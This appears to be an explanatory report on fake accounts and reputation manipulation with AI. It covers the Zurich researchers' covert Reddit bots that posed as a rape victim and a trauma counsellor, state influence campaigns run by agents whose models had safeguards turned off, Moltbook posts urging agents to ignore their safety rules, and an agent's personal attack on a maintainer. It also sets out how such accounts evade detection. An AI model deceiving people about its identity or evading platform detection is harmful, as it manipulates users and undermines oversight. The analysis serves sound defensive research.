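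Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article the magazine labels as AI-generated, summarises a study of 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed about 98% of them without merging, most often without giving a reason. This figure doesn't show that the maintainers judged correctly, because the study covered only contributions they had already decided were bad. A useful test would have independent reviewers look at the rejected contributions and count how many had been wrongly called slop.

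Caps and vouching probably reduce the number of pull requests that a maintainer has to read. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), the columnist Toomore Chiang argues that they don't solve the problem of trust, since the malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted. Chiang thinks projects most need more people to review code and better control over who can do what. The XZ case supports this, because every measure above applies to outsiders and Tan did the damage as an insider.

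### Judging the code instead of its author

MJ Rathbun's slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder", is a reasonable principle even though the agent used it in a personal attack. A maintainer can check whether a change works, or duplicates another one, without knowing who wrote it. Judging the code is also fairer to newcomers, whose accounts look much like disposable ones. Knowing who submitted a change tells a maintainer less than it used to, because a trusted contributor may now submit code that an AI wrote. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* argues that reputation can't replace evidence about the particular change, such as what it affects, how it was tested and who takes responsibility for it.

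AI-written code has also improved. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. If his project rejected them all, it would now lose a lot of good work.

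Reviewers already seem to follow the principle to some extent. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same as for human-written ones. These answers are self-reported, so reviewers' actual behaviour could be different.

The principle has two serious limits. Reading code properly takes time, so a maintainer with 50 pull requests and one free evening needs a way to choose which to read, and the author's record is the quickest. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests first asking newcomers for small signs of real engagement, such as explaining a change or responding to criticism. It warns, however, that if AI tools assess those signs, contributors may be able to fake them as easily as the code. AI agents can also do some of the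 reviewing. Vercel, a web software company, used them on a project with a backlog of almost 800 pull requests. This could make it practical to read everything if the agents are good enough.

The other limit is that some projects care about more than the code. Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's change because Matplotlib had reserved the task for a beginner, who could learn from it and perhaps become a regular contributor. Even a fast, correct solution from an agent would have defeated that purpose.

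For security, it is sensible to use an author's record to decide which code to read first, but dangerous to leave code unread because of it. Jia Tan's harmless early changes went through Collin, but Tan needed nobody's approval to publish the release with the backdoor. Requiring a second person to check every release would have given someone a chance to notice the backdoor, but Collin was already short of help and would most likely have asked Tan to do the checking.

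## AI accounts that earned standing on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts in a Reddit debate forum without telling its members, and several of the accounts built up a good reputation. Readers of such a forum can judge an argument on its merits, much as maintainers can judge code, but they mostly have to trust a commenter's claim to be a trauma counsellor.

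### Karma and deltas

Reddit is made up of forums called subreddits, whose members vote posts and comments up or down. An account's karma is a running score based on those votes. Many subreddits require some karma before an account can post, but karma doesn't unlock moderation tools the way points do on Stack Overflow.

The experiment took place in r/changemyview, which has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion, and every direct reply must challenge at least part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". An account's deltas are public, so they work as a second reputation score.

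### How the accounts worked

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary they never formally published. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which were leading models in 2024. For each post, the system chose one of three approaches at random:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
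- **Community style:** the reply came from a model with extra training on past comments that had earned deltas.

The system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content, so the accounts were only partly automated.

The accounts often claimed to be particular kinds of people. The moderators' post revealing the experiment, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists claims to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a particular identity, such as a race, a profession or being an immigrant. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled the comments with a language model and found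 no systematic errors in its identity labels when they checked a sample of 100.

### How persuasive were they?

The researchers compared the accounts' replies with direct replies by the forum's other users.

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Other users' replies | 3% | 2–3% |

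The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma between them. The personalised replies did better than 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic replies did almost as well, so guessing at posters' personal details seems to have added little. Training on the forum's own successful comments may even have made the replies worse.

These percentages are based on few cases. The accounts had replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI replies in the table earned only around 70 deltas.

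The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a success rate of about 8%. The researchers don't say whether they also dropped deleted posts when they calculated the 3% rate for other users. If they didn't, 8% is the fairer comparison, and the AI accounts were about three times as successful as other users, rather than up to six times.

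The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that some of those other users may have been using AI too. Also, a delta records only what someone wrote that day, so it can't show whether they still held the new opinion a month later.

No journal reviewed the study, and the researchers have promised not to publish it. The general result is still believable, though the size of the AI's advantage is much less certain. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the result fits laboratory experiments in which AI was more persuasive than most humans. The deltas were also public, so the moderators could invite members to look at them.

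### What Reddit caught and what it missed

The researchers started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Someone using a shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other members can't see their posts. The moderators wrote in their post that Reddit removed accounts for breaking its terms of service. Automated spam filters imposed the bans, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media article.

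Neither explanation shows that Reddit recognised AI writing. A spam filter could have reacted to the accounts' age, their network addresses or how quickly they started posting.

The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators listed them on 26 April 2025. Reddit therefore seems to have caught the accounts in their first two weeks or not at all. Perhaps filters are strictest with new accounts, and an account that survives this period soon has a history that makes it look ordinary.

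Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to a Reddit spokesperson, the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Reddit had caught 21 of the 34, but the 13 it missed must have written nearly all the comments that members could read. Reddit also hadn't known that the accounts it caught were part of an experiment.

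The 13 accounts showed few of the signs that the usual detection methods rely on. Together they posted about 10 to 15 times a day, or roughly once each, in a forum that gets some 7,000 posts a day. The released comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared in the same one, and a search for accounts acting in lockstep would have found nothing. The accounts deceived people about who they were, but there is no sign that they voted for one another, so their karma and deltas probably came from people who liked what they read.

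In hindsight, the writing had some regular features. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments included appeals to outside sources, 65% included appeals to personal experience and 93% included some disagreement or correction. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments contained no claim to authority.

That comparison is only suggestive, because the human figures come from other datasets. Jaidka and Ahmed say the AI comments still need to be compared with human comments from the same discussions. The pattern also reflects one team's instructions to models from 2024, and an operator using a current model could easily produce something different. Many honest members also write long comments with sources.

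The researchers reported that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated" the comments. But members may have suspected AI without feeling free to say so in ordinary discussions, since the moderators had to assure them that they could discuss the fake accounts under the announcement without breaking the forum's Rule 3.

The moderators apparently didn't know either until March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after the experiment had ended. As with Lourdes on Wikipedia, the case came to light because the operators confessed, which a marketing firm or a government would have had no reason to do.

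### The ethical objections

The researchers experimented on people who hadn't agreed to take part and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, which can't serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

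The moderators objected to the profiling and the invented identities. They also said that the university's ethics commission had approved values-based arguments, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

The researchers answered that asking for consent would have ruined the test, because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. In a comment quoted in ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit*, they argued that malicious actors could already use the same abilities to manipulate elections. They also insisted that none of the comments had argued for harmful positions, which is hard to accept because The Atlantic found one claiming some merit for the theory that the 9/11 attacks involved a "controlled demolition".

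The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It initially defended publication, saying the project gave "important insights" and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then announced "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

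The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That is a good answer to the claim that the researchers had no other way to study persuasion. But an offline test couldn't have shown that 13 of 34 accounts would go undetected for months, which is probably the experiment's most useful finding. Measuring that required live accounts, but none of them had to pose as a rape victim. Reddit could also have agreed to a test of its defences without warning every member.

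### Reddit's response

Reddit removed the remaining accounts and told Research Live that it had refined its automated tools to catch similar cases. In May 2025, Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

Checks of this kind should make fully automated accounts harder to run. They might not have stopped the Zurich accounts, because a person was reading every comment and could probably have passed a check for each account. To stop them, Reddit would have needed to know that the same few people were behind all 13, which is harder to verify and raises privacy problems on a site where most people use pseudonyms.

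Vivek (2026) reports in *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up* that by July 2026 Reddit was also using large language models to look for disguised marketing. Reddit is targeting brands and marketers who plant fake conversations about their products. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini may later repeat those conversations as trusted recommendations, so a few planted comments can reach people who never visit Reddit.

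Marketing accounts are probably easier to detect than the Zurich accounts were. A disguised advert eventually has to mention the product, so a language model can look for accounts that keep steering conversations towards one brand. An account that argues about housing one day and dog breeds the next doesn't show this pattern. Any such system will also mistake some honest customers for marketers, because they too recommend products they like.

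### AI agents that run whole networks

The Zurich team opened its own accounts and checked what they posted. By 2026, some operators had AI agents do both. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, citing security researchers and American officials who spoke anonymously.

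The operators downloaded Chinese AI models and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened networks of fake accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said. The officials said this was one of the first influence campaigns in which agents using Chinese models had handled every stage. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. Because these models run on the operators' own computers, their developers can't cut off access.

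Automating the first stage matters because Reddit caught 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts at that point. Losing that many is a nuisance for a small team that sets up accounts by hand, but much less of one if an agent can open replacements.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. They posted popular memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of most of the Times article. It doesn't give the number of accounts or how many of the followers were real. Followers are cheap to buy, and following an account takes much less effort than publicly telling it that it has changed your mind, so the figure shows that the accounts gained some visibility, but not that they persuaded anybody.

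Much less is known about the Chinese campaign, which officials described as an experiment with the same approach. Investigators concluded that both the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed. They called the agents' campaigns crude, which may partly explain how investigators found them. A network that posted as sparingly as the Zurich accounts would have been harder to spot.

Investigators traced two other campaigns to private Israeli companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called this a safety experiment to see how people could abuse poorly protected models, and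 admitted that the company should have told the platforms. The Zurich researchers had offered a similar defense. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but it would also suit an operator who wanted to inflame the argument. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

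## Ratings of AI agents by AI agents: ERC-8004 and Moltbook

The fake accounts on Reddit and Instagram targeted people, but AI agents now also deal with one another. Some hire and pay other agents for data, analysis or trading. Like a buyer on eBay, an agent hiring a stranger has to judge whether to trust it, and developers have responded as eBay did, with public ratings.

### How ERC-8004 works

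A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can delete or rewrite an entry. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee from a wallet, an account on the blockchain. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Within a week, it was also live on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

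ERC-8004 defines three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can sell this number like any other digital token. Ratings are attached to the number, so a buyer presumably gets the agent's reputation too.

In the reputation register, anyone with a wallet can rate an agent, except its owner and the people the owner has authorised to run it. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with more details, including proof of payment. The register identifies owners only by their wallets, so the ban on rating your own agent does little to stop self-review. For the same reason, nobody can tell from a rating whether an AI agent, a person or a simple script posted it.

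The third register is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the job. Nobody had launched it on these three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

### 155,000 ratings, almost none with proof

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the first two registers up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

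Most of the agents seem to exist only as registry entries. On Ethereum, 3% had a valid description file that listed at least one service, compared with 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. One stock description of a trading agent appeared 49,187 times, almost always on BNB Smart Chain.

Hardly any ratings came with proof that the rater had interacted with the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Many ratings had no readable file that could have held such proof, but 95% of the Ethereum ratings with a readable file also lacked both.

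A rating without proof of payment can still be honest. Some ratings record only whether an agent is online, which a monitoring program can check without buying anything. Other reviewers may have paid but left out the proof. To test this, Xiong and colleagues checked how many reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a system for small automatic payments. Only 6.2% had. The test misses free services and other ways of paying, but the result makes it unlikely that many paying customers left out the proof.

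The strongest evidence is that 11,800 (41%) of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a description file when the study ended. A few owners may have removed the link after their agents were rated, but reviewers probably could never have used the register to find out what most of these agents did or how to contact them.

### How many top ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is *M*. Someone who wants to raise the average to a target τ by adding *k* top ratings needs

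(nm + kM)/(n + k) ≥ τ, which gives k ≥ n(τ − m)/(M − τ).

If ten ratings average 80, the ceiling is 100 and the target is 90, then *k* is 10 × 10/10, or ten more ratings of 100. The target is halfway between the old average and the ceiling, so reaching it takes as many new ratings as old ones.

Most agents are much easier to promote than in this example. The median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Rated agents had 2.0 to 6.8 ratings each on average, depending on the blockchain, so a fake rating had few others to outweigh. The ten ratings in the example would cost about three cents on Base.

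In practice there is no ceiling of 100, because the register accepts any number up to 10^38, positive or negative. A single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

is therefore always enough. In the example it would be 11 × 90 − 10 × 80, or 190. The same method can ruin a good record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

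Honest entries can distort the average too, since reviewers also use the number to record sums of money, response times and yes-or-no answers. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 730 entries above 100 that recorded revenue. Adding a revenue of $1,600 to ten ratings of 80 gives a meaningless average of 218. Averaging only ratings with the same label sometimes helps, but under the label "review", some people used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

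Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study's comparison is a bit misleading, because past income isn't what someone would gain by faking one rating. The sums are also so small that few people have much reason to cheat yet, but a fake rating would cost the same if agents began to handle thousands of dollars.

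### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

A new wallet is empty, and posting a rating requires a fee, so somebody has to send the wallet money first. The blockchain records which wallet sent it. If one wallet was the first to send money to 80 reviewers, the same operator may control all 80. Anyone can see these payments, whereas Amazon can't see the PayPal refunds that sellers send to paid reviewers.

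Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, even if they used different blockchains. Then they removed every group's ratings and recalculated the scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
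| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

On Base, then, nearly nine in ten rated agents would have no reputation at all without the flagged reviewers.

### Could exchanges explain the shared funders?

Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it for ordinary money. An exchange sends cryptocurrency to thousands of unrelated customers from a few of its own wallets, so two strangers who used the same exchange could have the same first funder and look like one operator's accounts. Tracing the money further back makes these false matches more likely, because many trails eventually lead to an exchange.

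The study ignores first funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), because these may serve many unrelated people. But exchanges usually pay customers from ordinary wallets, so this rule wouldn't exclude them. Xiong and colleagues don't discuss exchanges, and they don't report how often wallets that never posted a rating share a first funder. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many flagged reviewers are false positives. Recounting without known exchange wallets would be a useful check.

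The payment records give another reason for doubt. On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and 713 of these were from flagged reviewers. The researchers take this as a sign that a claimed proof means little, because nobody verifies it. But they also traced 668 of the proofs to real payments into an account shared by all users of one agent marketplace, so more than 600 of the flagged ratings must refer to real payments. Some operators may have been paying their own agents, or reviewers may have cited other people's payments. But the marketplace may instead have put the first money into its customers' wallets, which would make genuine customers look like a single group.

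Some groups are much harder to explain away:

- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 then never did anything again.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day. That is about 74% of all the ratings on that blockchain.
- On Ethereum, nine wallets gave three agents 90 ratings between them, and 89% of these were exactly 100.

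Customers of an exchange wouldn't behave so uniformly. The method can also miss fakes: a smart contract funded the 80 wallets on Base, and the main count leaves out such funders. The percentages in the table could be wrong in either direction, but there is little doubt that coordinated wallets posted most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain.

The flagged ratings may not all have been meant to promote agents. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, scores on Ethereum typically fell by 7 points, as they would if the flagged ratings had inflated them. But scores typically rose by about 10 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9 on Base, so the flagged ratings there had lowered them. Operators could have been attacking rivals, but I suspect automated services were giving out middling scores in bulk, since 73% of the ratings from the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain were exactly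 70.

### Was the average ever meant to show trust?

The standard's designers can fairly reply that they never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. In their first draft, De Rossi and colleagues expected that scoring would mostly happen outside the blockchain, in specialised services. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that "Sybil attacks are still possible". It describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, so that others can build systems that also judge the reviewers. In the version now in use, the built-in summary works only if the person requesting it supplies a list of reviewers to count.

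This answers the charge that the standard is broken, but users still need a score they can rely on. Xiong and colleagues reply that the promised systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet, and that any such system would have to work from the same unproven ratings. One service, Helixa, already ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. The researchers say most users of the ratings don't filter reviewers, but they give no figures. The harm depends on how many agents act on the raw numbers. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that decides payments directly from a global score has no built-in limit on its losses.

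The designers also dropped two protections between the later draft and the live version. In that draft, scores had to be between 0 and 100, which would have stopped one extreme number from deciding an average. A reviewer also needed the agent's permission, which the agent was supposed to give when it accepted a job. The designers more or less admitted in the draft that an operator could still give permission to its own sockpuppets. But strangers couldn't have attacked an agent's score without permission.

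### What would make the ratings harder to fake

Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median rating instead of the average and limiting how much each reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would keep the rating of −155,000 from distorting an agent's score, but it wouldn't do much against many less extreme fake ratings. If ten ratings are all 80, ten new ratings of 100 move both the median and the average to 90.

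Requiring proof of a real payment should help more, although it is weaker here than on Amazon, where every bought review costs the seller goods and fees. Operators can pay their own agents for unneeded jobs and lose only the fees. A marketplace that takes a cut of each payment would make this more expensive, and the researchers propose giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.

They also propose limiting the total influence of reviewers with the same funder. That limit would have sharply reduced the effect of the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain. But if exchange wallets count as funders, thousands of honest customers would share one limit, so the register would first need a way to handle exchange wallets.

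### Moltbook and its votes

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a site much like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. People take part through agents they run with software such as OpenClaw. The agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts, which gives each post a score.

Those scores are hard to trust. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the site's first nine days, from 28 January to 5 February. The top post had a score of 730,718, although the data covered only about 27,000 agents. Either a huge number of accounts outside the data had voted for it or the count was wrong. A wrong count is quite plausible, because one agent had published a flaw in the voting system, along with code that sent 50 votes at once.

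The researchers also report that posts they classed as attacks, such as calls for agents to ignore their safety rules, scored six times as high as other posts on average. But the four highest-scoring attack posts received more than half of the group's points. If those four scores were inflated, most of the difference disappears.

### Are 14% or 66% of the agents puppets?

Zhang and colleagues looked for agents that seemed independent but might have the same owner, and found signs of coordination in 3,734 of 27,270 (13.7%). Lu, Meng and colleagues followed the site until March in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (2026). They classed 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%) as "puppets", their term for coordinated fake accounts. Both studies flagged any agent that showed at least one of four signals, but their signals were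 very different.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Identical text under different names | Very similar text, including an agent repeating itself |
| Timing | Two agents active in mostly the same ten-minute periods | Three posts in a row less than a second apart |
| Groups | Names that differ only by a number | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds |
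| Other | Agents replying to their own posts | More than 847 posts in three months |

The largest part of the 66.1% comes from the 98,504 agents, or 56% of the total, flagged for rapid posting. Lu and colleagues reason that no human could post three times within a couple of seconds. On Reddit, such posting would be good evidence that a member is probably a program pretending to be a person, but every Moltbook account is supposed to be a program. An agent that reads several discussions and then sends all its replies together will post in a burst, which is not evidence of whether its owner has other agents. Fast replies are also normal on the site, where Zhang and colleagues found that the median wait for a first comment was 16 seconds.

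Without the rapid-posting signal, the share of puppets falls to about 47%. Nearly all of those agents had repeated themselves or one another, and the study doesn't separate the two. This matters because an agent that repeats itself isn't necessarily a sockpuppet. One comment associated with an agent called botcrong appeared 10,637 times in the first nine days. Of the four signals, only posting together in one thread requires several accounts to act at once, and it flagged just 27 agents.

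The share of agents counted as puppets depends as much on the threshold as on the definitions. It drops from 66.1% to 37.0% if an agent has to show at least two signals, and only 32 agents still count if they have to show three.

Lu and colleagues checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. But they had no list of who owned which accounts, so the check could confirm that an account posted in bursts or repeated itself, but not who controlled it. They also describe the 66.1% figure as a lower bound because their method would miss reworded copies, but this holds only if the flagged accounts really were puppets.

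The 13.7% figure is closer to what "sockpuppet" usually means, because three of its four signals compare different accounts. It includes some clear cases, such as agents with 136 different names that posted the same instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. In another, two agents, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods in which either was active.

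Other cases are weaker. The fourth signal, replying to your own post, flagged 1,183 agents but doesn't suggest a second account. Without it, the total could be as low as 9.4%. The largest family of numbered names had 141 members, all beginning with "coalition_node_", which does little to hide a connection between them. Similar hours can also mislead, because activity on the site followed the working day in North America and Europe, and two owners may run their agents at the same times.

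The two studies also covered different periods. An agent has more chances to trigger a signal in three months than in nine days, and puppets may really have become more common on the site after the first week. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations from the effect of the definitions.

Moltbook itself could better identify agents with the same owner, because some owners have linked their agents to accounts on X. Lu and colleagues found a verified X account for 35% of the 149,574 agents whose profiles they had. Checking which agents share an X account would show directly which have the same owner, though it would miss owners who use several X accounts or none.

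## Which detection signals hold up against capable AI agents

Every account on Moltbook is supposed to be a program, so fluent writing and fast posting don't help identify the fake ones. Sites built for people have a milder version of this problem, because some of their honest users now write with AI or use agents to act for them.

A detection signal works when faking it takes something the operator is short of. For human operators that was often time, because writing messages, varying the wording and keeping every account busy took months. Capable agents save most of that time, but they don't supply phones, goods, money or living people. The table applies this test to each kind of signal. The confidence levels are judgements based on the documented cases, few of which tested a signal against capable agents.

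| Signal | What a faker needs | What agents make cheap | What stays costly | Verdict (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A different voice for each account | Nearly all of it | Very little | Weak on its own (high) |
| Timing | Patience | Waiting, and keeping irregular hours | Meeting customers' deadlines | Good against busy sellers, weak against patient operators (moderate) |
| Links between accounts | Accounts with no shared history | New accounts, where joining is almost free | New accounts that each need a phone or a purchase | Strong where accounts are costly (moderate) |
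| Devices and addresses | Separate machines and connections | Running many accounts at once | Hardware and connections | Useful as supporting evidence (moderate) |
| Money trails | Payments that don't share a source | Very little | Funding accounts and paying suppliers | Strong for anyone who can see the payments (moderate) |
| Proof of interaction | Real purchases or real work | Digital work, including code | Goods, delivery and fees | Strong where the interaction is expensive (high) |
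| Verified identity | A real person for each account | Very little | Recruiting or renting people | Limits the number of accounts, not dishonesty (moderate) |
| Conduct after gaining privileges | A record free of abuse | Years of good behaviour | Getting the result without a harmful act | Hard to avoid forever, but often late (high) |

### Writing and AI-text detectors

Similar writing used to be good evidence that one person ran several accounts. On Wikipedia, Raszewski and De Kock's program reached 69% precision on single edits. AI weakens this evidence because one operator can use it to give each account a different style, and unrelated people who use the same chatbot can end up sounding alike.

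A site could look for AI writing, but people are bad at recognising it. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study in which 4,600 participants couldn't pick out self-descriptions written by a language model. It also cites an experiment in which judges compared a person with a model imitating one. They chose the model as the human 73% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

Software can do better on familiar material, but the detector that Schäfer and colleagues tested did worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. A website gets text on many topics and from models newer than its detector, so the results on unfamiliar text are probably a better guide to how well a detector would work there.

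Long records also produce more false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the posts that people write themselves. If its errors are independent, an honest member with 50 posts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false flag. Looking at the share of flagged posts instead would solve the problem only if the errors were independent, and the detector would probably flag someone repeatedly if their natural style resembled a chatbot's.

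Even correctly detecting AI-written text may not help much, because many honest people also write with AI. Comparing posts still catches careless operators who post the same message under many names.

### Timing and links between accounts

An agent can wait for months without being paid, which weakens tests that look for bursts of activity. The 13 Zurich accounts that survived on Reddit each posted about once a day and almost never appeared in the same discussion.

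Customers who buy fake votes or stars usually want them quickly. Some sellers of GitHub stars promise delivery within hours, and a vote on a new Wikipedia administrator normally closes after a week. Accounts working to such deadlines tend to act in lockstep, a pattern that helped StarScout find 76% of the accounts in a known malware operation. Timing should remain a useful signal against these sellers, but someone building one record for one purpose may have no deadline.

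On Amazon, He and colleagues found that shared reviewers identified products with bought reviews somewhat better than review text did, because few people are willing to write such reviews and sellers end up using the same ones. AI agents ease that shortage only where a new account costs almost nothing. If operators never reuse an account, a site may be unable to tell which ones were responsible, as in Guo, Hu and Zhang's simulation.

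The votes or reviews still have to go to whatever the operator wants to promote, however many accounts deliver them. A site can therefore discount distorted ratings without blaming anyone. It shouldn't punish a seller only because a product gets a sudden rush of support, since real fans can cause one too.

### Devices, payments and purchases

Having many accounts on one phone should remain a useful detection signal, because AI agents don't make phones cheaper and separate hardware for every account is expensive. The classifier that Hernandez and colleagues trained caught about 94% of paid reviewers' phones, which typically had many more accounts on them than ordinary phones did. Shared network addresses will probably become weaker evidence, since many honest people's agents may run on the same companies' servers.

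Payments are harder to disguise because somebody has to fund the accounts. In the clearest case, Xiong and colleagues used public blockchain records to find that 20 wallets with a single funder had posted about 74% of the agent ratings on BNB Smart Chain. Outside public blockchains, the evidence is usually split between companies, so payment records are most useful to investigators who can combine them and rule out innocent links between accounts.

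Proof of interaction is a stronger signal when the interaction is more expensive. An agent can write a blender review for almost nothing, but someone still has to buy the blender to provide proof of purchase. This limits the number of fake reviews, though it doesn't prove that a review is honest. If an agent's service costs a fraction of a cent, requiring proof of payment adds very little to the cost of a fake rating.

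Code is different because agents can now do the real work. An accepted fix used to be evidence of a contributor's skill and effort. Acceptance is still evidence that the fix is good, but it no longer shows that a person put time into it.

### Conduct after gaining privileges

An operator can behave well for years but usually wants to use the account for something in the end. Wifione removed criticism of a business school, and Jia Tan published a backdoor. AI agents may make the labour cheaper, but the operator still needs that final step, so conduct is the hardest signal to avoid altogether.

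It also tends to come late, as it did in both cases. An agent that did only useful work until the harmful act would give no earlier warning.

### What a trusted account costs

A simple model shows how cheap labour changes the operator's position. The cost of one trusted account is

C = L + I + pF,

where *L* is labour and *I* is identity and infrastructure, such as phone numbers and internet connections. The last term is the expected loss, which is the chance of getting caught (*p*) multiplied by what the operator would then lose (*F*).

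The Eostrix account on Wikipedia provides a range for *L*. Readers of the article by Artoria2e5 and colleagues estimated the work at between 48 and just over 700 hours, which would cost $480 to about $7,000 at $10 an hour.

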